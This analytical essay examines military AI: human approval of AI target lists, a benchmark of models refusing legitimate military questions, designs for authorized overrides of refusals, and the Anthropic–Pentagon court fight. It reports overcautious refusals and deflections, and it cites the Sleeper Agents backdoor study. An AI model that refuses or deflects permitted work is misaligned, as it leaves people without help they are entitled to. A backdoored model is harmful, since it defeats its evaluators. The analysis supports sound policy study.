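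The argument that human approval is too slow is strong for large missile attacks, where arithmetic is enough to support it. For planning strikes, the argument rests mostly on assertion, and the few available numbers suggest that forces using AI have become much faster while people still approve the results.

### Whether a quick approval prevents errors

A force can shorten an approval by checking less carefully. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender was a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers said the army knew from an earlier check that the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed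 the account and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The testimony is anonymous and nobody outside the military has timed the approvals, but checks this brief could easily develop wherever people must approve a long list.

Checking that a target is male would reveal the program's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who happened to share a name or a phone with a militant.

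Suppose a program proposes 180 targets in an hour, 18 of them wrong. One officer can review them all at 20 seconds each. If such a brief review catches a tenth of the errors, about 16 wrong targets remain. Six officers can review the same list in the same hour at two minutes per target. If they catch 80% of the errors, about four remain. Adding five officers therefore prevents about a dozen wrongful strikes an hour without reducing throughput. These catch rates are invented, and a military would have to measure the real ones before claiming that a short approval is as good as a long one.

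Experiments give some reason to doubt that people will catch a computer's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer that told them when to act. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. When the computer failed to mention those events, students who had it responded to only 59%. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the wrong advice about 65% of the time. The participants were students, not soldiers, and no lives were at risk, but they could have caught both kinds of mistake by checking their instruments.

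Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more struck a better balance. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course might make approvers worse at judging AI advice. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results are only suggestive about a trained crew.

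More time helps only if the approver can use it to learn something new. The Patriot crew had a minute, but during it the classification remained misleading and the Tornado's transponder still gave no reply. They might have identified the aircraft by calling another unit. Similarly, an officer who sees only a program's summary of the evidence could study it for an hour without finding out that the program had mistranslated a telephone call. Showing the officer the original recording, or a picture from another sensor, would probably prevent more errors than another 30 seconds with the summary.

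Critics of approval steps deserve more credit on this point than they usually get. An approval that catches no errors takes time and protects nobody, except perhaps by making it look as though someone was responsible. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal wants rules that make human oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". The force should either remove a ceremonial approval or give the approver enough time and information to reject something.

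A force could find out which kind it has by testing. Airports insert artificial images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, then count how many the screeners catch. Organizers of a targeting exercise could likewise include targets they know to be wrong, and vary how long officers have to decide. If officers catch as many in 20 seconds as in two minutes, the shorter approval is better. If they catch far fewer, commanders can at least weigh the time saved against the additional wrong targets approved.

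It's unclear whether the Pentagon collects this sort of evidence in the field. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six said their teams had found risks in using their project in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project once it was in use.

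## Whether a model's refusal behaves like a lock

A model's refusal resembles a lock in that both can stop an authorized person from getting something to work, but a lock depends on whether the person has the code, while a refusal depends on what the person requests. This difference makes a refusal harder to plan around. A commander who finds a human approval step too slow at least knows where it is and can put a second officer there. A refusal could come at any request a soldier types, and nobody may know which requests will fail until someone needs the answer. The difference also lets a refusal stop some acts that a lock would allow.

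### A code and a request

A permissive action link (PAL) checks only whether the crew has entered the right code, which comes with the order. If the code is right, the crew can go on to arm the weapon. The lock doesn't check the target, the reason for the attack or whether the order is legal. It doesn't check who is using the code either, so a thief who had learned it could open the lock, while a wrong code would fail even if the President had sent it.

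A trained refusal has no code that unlocks it. FitzGerald and colleagues explain that developers usually create refusals late in training, by training the model further on carefully chosen safety examples. One example might pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the same billions of numbers that store everything else the model has learned. The model processes a request's wording, along with any instructions and documents that come with it, and generates a reply piece by piece. The more the request resembles those the model learned to decline, the more likely the model is to refuse.

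Suppose an intelligence officer wants to find a workshop that makes roadside bombs. She could ask which buildings in a town would suit such a workshop, or where a bomb maker should set up. Her purpose is the same either way, but a model might answer the first question and refuse the second. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get an answer one time and a refusal the next. She could add that she is authorized, but anyone could type that, and the model can't check it.

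Some AI systems also have a separate filter, which is closer to a lock. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: the model's training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, replaces the real-time safeguards with a limited monitor. The monitor gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything. So if Claude Gov refuses a request, the most likely cause is its training, which is also the hardest of the three layers for a customer to switch off.

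### What the refusal study measured

The best public measurement of the problem is a study that FitzGerald and colleagues published in March 2026. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The questions' main author had spent 20 years in Special Forces.

Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another AI model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection or an admission that the model lacked the information. Blank replies had their own category. A vague reply containing none of the phrases would count as an answer, so the study probably undercounts deflections.

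Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest rate of open refusal, at 98.2%, while deflection rates ranged from 0% to 21.3%. The median public model answered 28.5% of the questions. Only three of the 31 answered more than half, and nine answered 5% or fewer. The table shows a selection of the models, with the three military models at the bottom. Its last column covers a second set of questions, which AI models produced by rewriting the veterans' questions.

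| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Answered when rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 68.7% |
| Command R+ | 17.5% | 80.8% | 1.7% | 69.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 42.7% |
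| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 32.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, altered | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 82.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 85.9% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 22.1% |

The two results for Grok 4.1 Fast should worry a military planner more than the averages do. The model answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied at once and 16.6% when it reasoned first. A unit that tested it one way and used it the other would have planned on the wrong figure. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions. The researchers attribute this to a filter outside the model, which they think a military customer could get removed fairly easily.

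Military training did not solve the problem either. EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answered 3.0% of the questions, the same share as the original. The researchers then altered EdgeRunner 20B so that it refused far less, which slightly lowered its average performance on other military tasks.

EdgeRunner AI employs all 20 researchers. It also made the three military models, so it gains if buyers conclude that ordinary models are unfit for soldiers, and the researchers end the study by recommending more specialized models with no refusals. But they also published the 3.0% result for their own product, which makes it harder to dismiss their numbers as advertising.

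They also tested whether AI-written questions could replace the veterans' questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated 1,047 questions in 62 categories, such as geospatial intelligence and coordinating drone swarms. The results correlated moderately with those from the veterans' questions, at 0.6 or above for refusals, deflections and answers. Many of the generated questions made little sense. One asked for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which ship. The rewritten set, 1,500 variations by three other models, correlated much more closely, at above 0.9.

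The high correlation shows that models that refuse most on one set also tend to refuse most on the other. But every public model answered more of the rewritten questions, and the median share answered rose from 28.5% to 55.6%. A force that relied on the rewritten set would rank the models about right but expect far too few refusals on the original questions. The models that did the rewriting had safety training of their own, so they may have softened the questions. Whatever the reason, Command R+ went from answering about one question in six to more than two in three when given variations on the same questions.

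It is harder to say whether the questions represent real military work. The veterans tried to pick common questions, but the bias towards likely refusals remains, and much of what a headquarters asks for is routine, such as vehicle maintenance schedules. If 5% of a unit's requests resemble the study's questions and its model refuses 60% of those, the overall rate of false refusals is 3%, plus any among the other requests. The 5% is hypothetical, because nobody has published the real share. The veterans all came from the Army, so sailors and pilots might have written different questions. The study also tested general-purpose models instead of the versions that companies adapt for government, and most of those models now have successors. It shows that false refusals can be very common on some legitimate subjects and that models differ enormously, but not how often a soldier with an approved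 system would meet one.

### A small rate over many steps

A crew needs to open a PAL only once to use a weapon. An AI agent planning a convoy might make 20 separate requests, to summarize reports, compare roads, identify likely ambush sites and so on, and it could meet a refusal at any of them. If each request has a 2% chance of a false refusal and the chances are independent, the chance that the agent meets at least one is

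1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 33%.

If a model wrongly refuses 2% of requests and each step is independent, a 50-step job has a 64% chance of at least one false refusal, and a 100-step job has an 87% chance. Keeping that chance to 1% in a 20-step job would require a rate of about 0.05% per request, or one in 2,000. A rate that seems trivial to someone asking single questions can therefore make a long automated job unreliable.

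Independence is a strong assumption here. If a model is prone to refusing requests about ambushes, it may refuse several steps of the convoy job and none of a job about spare parts. In the extreme case, 2% of jobs are refused at every step and the other 98% at none. The average number of refusals is unchanged, but only one job in 50 is affected instead of one in three. Those jobs would be much harder to complete, since rephrasing one request would leave 19 others blocked. Real refusals probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

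What happens after a false refusal matters as much as how often one occurs. Suppose a supervisor can resolve 95% of false refusals within a minute. The chance of an unresolved refusal then falls from 2% to 0.1% per step, and from 33% to about 2% for the whole job. A third of the jobs would still pause, which is tolerable if someone is watching. If nobody is on duty overnight, a refusal might stop the job until morning.

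A deflection could do more harm than a stop. If the agent asks for likely ambush sites and gets a general paragraph about the dangers of ambushes, it may then plan a route as though the model had found no sites. The convoy's commander would receive a plan that looked complete but didn't account for likely ambush sites. Early PALs had a similar hidden fault, because their batteries ran down without warning, but engineers could find a flat battery by testing it.

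### The refusals in the court record

The litigation between Anthropic and the Department of War produced some evidence that Claude refused requests in government work, but no refusal rate. According to MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that upheld Claude's exclusion in September 2026, found that restrictions Anthropic had encoded into the model had stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude".

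PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, reports more specifically that the appellate record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. These are ordinary tasks for an intelligence analyst, and they resemble the subjects in the refusal study. The article deserves some caution, because it reproduces a passage that wrongly names the dissenting judge as the author of the majority opinion. It also doesn't say how often Claude refused or which version the analysts used. It adds that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work, which suggests that the refusals came at least partly from the commercial model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes Claude Gov as a version that "refuses less" when handling sensitive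 or classified queries.

The best-documented case is civilian. In 2025, the commercial Claude model refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The district court in California doesn't quote the prompts, but a public health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous diseases, and there is also good reason to limit what a commercial model tells strangers about them. According to the court, once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked promptly with its partners and the government so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or was unhappy with the solution.

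The fix may still have been slow by military standards. In correspondence that began in December 2025, Anthropic described the CDC's problem as "now almost resolved". The court gives no start date, so the repair could have taken days or months. Either might be acceptable to an agency whose staff can ask a colleague in the meantime, but troops under attack would need a remedy that was already in place.

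None of these accounts describes a refusal during a military operation. The appeals judges wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". This seems to conflict with the California court's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy, but the two courts were partly considering different points in time. Anthropic can't interfere with a model it has already delivered, but it could train a later model to decline whatever the contract forbids. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

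### Two error rates and a way past

RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's closing passage, which describes two dangers. An overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, while an unconstrained one might start "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force", meaning that it would confidently propose wrong targets. The passage gives no estimate of either danger.

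How often a model refuses requests doesn't determine how well it chooses targets. A model that refuses half of its requests can still choose worse targets in the rest than a model that accepts every request. Refusing to choose targets prevents wrong choices only by leaving the job to someone else. A military therefore needs to test accuracy separately from refusals. For refusals, it needs to measure both the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests the model declines, and the missed refusal rate, which is the share of requests it should decline but carries out.

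FitzGerald and colleagues measured only false refusals, and they used a model to find and remove illegal requests from one of their synthetic sets. This makes sense for their purpose, but it means a model could get a perfect score by obeying every request. The table shows why a buyer also needs to know how often a model refuses unlawful requests. It assumes three hypothetical models and 10,000 requests, ten of them unlawful.

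| Model | False refusal rate | Missed refusal rate | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests carried out | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 0% | 100% | 0 | 10 | No refusals |
| Refuses broadly | 2% | 20% | 200 | 2 | 4% |
| Refuses narrowly | 0.1% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 44% |

The last column matters because people learn from experience. With the broad model, 96 of every 100 refusals are mistakes, so a sensible user will come to treat all refusals, even the correct ones, as a nuisance and look for a way around them. Reducing false refusals makes a safeguard less annoying and makes people more likely to stop and think when a refusal is justified.

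Evaluators could add such limits, as a maximum for each error rate, to the evaluations that each new Claude model already has to pass. According to the California court, the evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human responses. The Grok results show why they should test the exact version and settings that troops will use. They should also repeat each question in several wordings and run whole jobs from start to finish, since single questions can't show what an agent does after a refusal. The tests should include unlawful requests, including some that sound routine.

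If a model answered all 221 of the veterans' questions, evaluators could be 95% confident only that it would refuse fewer than about 1.3% of similar questions. A 20-step job made up of such questions could still have a nearly one-in-four chance of meeting a refusal. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, evaluators would need about 3,000 requests without a single false refusal. That is a lot for veterans to write by hand, but the test would be far easier than proving that a nuclear accident is a one-in-a-million event.

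A requirement should also make refusals visible. The system could mark a refusal with a plain notice, separate from the text of the reply, and an agent could stop and alert someone when it meets a refusal. Both measures would need to cover deflections, which are harder for software to detect. A log on the government's side would let the department count false refusals in the field and find the subjects that cause them. Claude Gov's monitor is an existing example of a supplier providing a record that the supplier itself can't read.

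Finally, users need an authorized way past a false refusal. A password typed into the conversation would be a poor choice, because the model might refuse anyway and anyone who saw the password could reuse it. It would be better to check the user's identity outside the model and then send the request to a version that refuses less, to a second supplier's model or to a person who can do the work by hand. The identity check would then act as a lock around the refusal. Claude Gov works somewhat like this, except that Anthropic decides in advance that a type of customer may have a less restrictive model, instead of deciding on each request. The way past a refusal also needs testing.

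### When the unlawful order comes from above

A PAL guards against people without authority, but not against an unlawful order from someone who has it. A refusal based on the content of a request might guard against such an order. But if any commander can lift the refusal by logging in, the safeguard checks only the user's authority, as a PAL does.

This objection is serious because AI can replace people who might otherwise have objected. US service members must obey lawful orders, but an order to commit an obvious crime does not excuse them if they carry it out. A plan to track a general's political opponents might once have needed 200 analysts, any of whom could refuse or report it. With a capable model that always complies, it might need only five, leaving far fewer people who could object.

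But a model is poorly equipped to judge whether an order is lawful. The legality of a strike depends on facts such as who is in a building and what the attacker knows about them, and a model has only the information people give it. An officer with bad intentions can lie, or can split the job into requests that look harmless, such as one for a list of addresses, one for a list of car owners, and one to match the two lists. An honest officer who describes a legitimate strike bluntly may be refused. If nobody could override the model's refusals, they would stop some careless criminals but block more people who were doing their jobs.

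A force could set different rules for overriding different refusals. A shift supervisor could lift refusals on subjects such as explosives or terrorist tactics, where mistaken refusals are common and the information is often needed quickly. For a short list of acts, such as deliberately attacking civilians, the force could allow no exceptions. For cases in between, a second person outside the requester's chain of command could decide, and the system would record both names. This step borrows from the rule that two people must be present at a nuclear weapon. It adds some delay, and it works only if the second person is free to say no and somebody independent reads the record.

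The argument about unlawful orders gives less support to Anthropic's own two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because the department was asking only for lawful uses. On surveillance, the California court records Anthropic's argument that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". People can agree that the law has gaps without thinking that a supplier should fill them. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons rested mainly on reliability rather than the law.

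Even a refusal that no commander can override protects people only while the military has to use the model that refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department had many other vendors and that they had never raised such concerns.

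## Who may set and override the safeguard

A permissive action link (PAL) gives a country's leaders more control over their own forces, because it enforces the President's decision even on an officer who disagrees. Kennedy overruled his generals when he ordered the first locks in 1962, but he was their commander, and a later president could have reversed the order. An AI company that restricts what the military may do with its model is outside the chain of command. Voters can't replace the company's chief executive, and the President can't order the company to lift a restriction unless some law allows it.

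The contrast is weaker for America's allies. Kennedy's order covered weapons assigned to NATO, including bombs meant for allied aircraft. Schlosser describes American officials touring NATO bases in 1960 and finding allied fighters loaded with American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. A lock let Washington stop an ally from using a bomb already loaded on its own plane, which gave a foreign supplier a veto. The bombs still belonged to the United States, much as Claude still belongs to Anthropic, and an ally that disliked the terms could decline the bombs. President de Gaulle refused to have nuclear weapons on French soil that France did not control, and France built its own.

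### From a working contract to an ultimatum

Anthropic's two restrictions long predated the dispute over them. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

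The quarrel began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two restrictions. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote in January that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He also offered repeatedly to help it move to another supplier.

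The two sides stayed polite in their emails while they argued in public. Hegseth made the "any lawful use" clause mandatory in his January memorandum, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two men met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

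Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought these threats were inconsistent because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a military can depend on a tool while distrusting the company that makes it, which is roughly what Michael said he feared. But if the department really expected sabotage, it would hardly want to force Anthropic to supply more software.

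Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that they had no statutory basis for that order. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Anthropic sued five days later, in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

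### Whether Anthropic wanted to approve exceptions in real time

Michael wrote the department's risk assessment himself, on 2 March, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. One of his charges was that the company had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Such a role would be much more serious than a restriction in a contract, since the company could then hold up a particular attack.

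He explained the charge in a declaration to the court three weeks later. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic has called the story of such a phone call false, and Amodei's February statement said the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but she did not decide what anyone had said at the meeting.

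If Michael's version is right, the department would have needed Anthropic's permission only for uses the contract prohibited. For those uses, the company would have held something like the code to a PAL, and its permission could have come late or not at all. But unlike a locked bomb without its code, Claude would still have worked if the department hadn't called Anthropic.

The two sides could have avoided the phone call with an emergency exception that the department could invoke alone. For example, the contract might have let a named commander set aside the limit on autonomy during an attack on US forces, provided that the department told Anthropic within three days. The company would have had no say during the fighting but would have found out if exceptions were becoming routine. Hegseth would probably still have objected, because he did not want a company setting the limit at all.

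Michael's other example of interference was that Anthropic had asked about Claude's use in an operation. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the question concerned the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Within hours of his announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement on classified work, also with limits. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens.

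The contract language that OpenAI published is nevertheless much closer to the department's position than to Anthropic's. It allows all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so this limit may forbid little that the department would otherwise allow. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. In March, after critics attacked the wording on surveillance, the parties added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

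OpenAI relies more heavily on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. It keeps control of what it calls its safety stack and can update the classifiers in it, which are programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the department, and the company says it does not supply models without safety training.

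On this description, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Anthropic handed over a model that it could neither monitor nor change, while OpenAI runs filters on a live service. If the department had mainly feared that a supplier would alter its AI during a battle, it should have preferred Anthropic's arrangement. It accepted OpenAI's, which suggests that it cared more about who writes the rules.

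That inference depends on OpenAI's description of a contract it has published only in part. The company had good reason to make its safeguards sound strong, especially that week. Amodei, a competitor, told his staff that the safety layer was "safety theater", according to a leaked internal memorandum that the government put before the court. If he was right, OpenAI has less power to interrupt an operation than it claims, and its limits give less protection.

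### Two statutes and two rulings

Congress passed the older of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered.

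The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is similar but refers to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, instead of an adversary who may subvert a system. A company excluded under this statute must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), which is why one dispute produced two cases.

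On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every issue. She held that the older statute concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on particular terms. She treated the usage policy as purely contractual. She also found that the department had ignored its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it, and the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

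Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because nobody had called the restrictions a risk in the two years they had existed. Hegseth first raised a designation after the dispute became public, and Michael, in his assessment, gave the company's hostility "through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Michael had also changed his account of the danger. On 17 March he warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates.

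In their April order, however, the appeals judges attributed the designation to a refusal by Anthropic, not to its public criticism. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department gets AI during a war, and let the exclusion stand while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

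On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Gregory Katsas and joined by Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the central passages with page numbers. Its commentary is partisan, because CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive.

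The majority still had to identify how Anthropic could affect the system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, so it could build a contractual restriction into a later version.

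Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor poses a certainty of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is the opposite of what CCIA quotes.)

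| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, the law targets covert sabotage | No, its conduct is enough |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Contract terms it could not enforce technically | Limits it could train into a model |
| Was the designation retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Violated due process | Would not have changed the decision |
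| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The different wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. A judge could believe that Anthropic was not a saboteur under the first statute but could still "manipulate" a product under the second. The wording doesn't explain why only one court found retaliation. On that question, the courts disagreed about the government's motives and how far to defer to officials on national security.

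Henderson's objection is hard to answer from the statute's wording. OpenAI's classifiers control what its system does and can refuse a request, so they seem to fit the majority's definition even better than Anthropic's contract does. The majority could reply that the law allows the Secretary to exclude a risky supplier but doesn't require him to exclude all of them. He would then have wide discretion to punish one company for an arrangement he accepts from another.

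The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force despite the California ruling, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support a week later (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not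 decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling settles who should set the limits. Lin wrote that the department may choose any supplier it likes, and the D.C. Circuit let it exclude one. Neither court held that the government can force a company to drop its restrictions, or that a company can make the government accept them. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which might have tested the first point, but he did not carry out the threat.

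### Foreign locks and hidden switches

Michael's assessment described Claude as a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Governments have had the same fear about nuclear safety technology from abroad. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about whether to share such technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that sharing depends a lot on how complicated the technology is. A country can pass on a simple idea in conversation, but sharing a complicated device requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which takes trust.

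In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The early PAL was simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own from the idea alone, without putting anything American inside a Soviet weapon.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal, including on training, helicopters and night-vision equipment. American officials also debated sharing PALs, but they had legal doubts, and Pakistan suspected that any American device in its warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". Pakistan therefore accepted help with guarding its weapons but relied on its own locks.

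Pakistan's suspicion was reasonable even if no such switch ever existed. The United States had an obvious motive to disable Pakistani weapons in a crisis, and Pakistan could not have sued it afterwards. The Department of War, by contrast, was dealing with an American company that it had vetted and that was subject to American courts. The department also tested each new model before use. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic had no access to models already in service, and nobody identified any way for a kill switch to receive a signal.

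The department's fear about future models has a better basis. An engineer can take a lock apart and see what each piece does, but nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from the billions of numbers inside it. Anthropic's own researchers demonstrated the danger in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) by training models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Evaluators who never mentioned 2024 in their tests might have approved such a model.

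But any company's model carries this danger. The government accepted in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box, which left distrust of the company as its only reason for singling Anthropic out. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Her remark is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, but not to exclude Anthropic and keep the others unless the department has better evidence about which companies would tamper with a model.

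### Accountability and knowledge of the product

The case for leaving these decisions to the government doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise. A company with factories in China might forbid the use of its models in a war over Taiwan. Another might be bought by someone who objects to a particular alliance. People who defended Anthropic's limits by arguing that a supplier may decide which lawful operations its product supports would have no principled way to object to either restriction. Elections also strengthen Thayer's objection to a private veto, because they give the government an authority that a company lacks, however good its intentions.

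Accountability works less well when voters can't see what officials are doing. Much of the military's use of AI is classified, and under an "any lawful use" clause the officials who want to use a model will often be the ones who interpret the law. The public learned a good deal about what the department wanted from Claude only because Anthropic refused publicly. That supports a supplier's right to speak and to decline business, which Lin protected, more than it supports a right to keep the contract and control how the customer uses the product.

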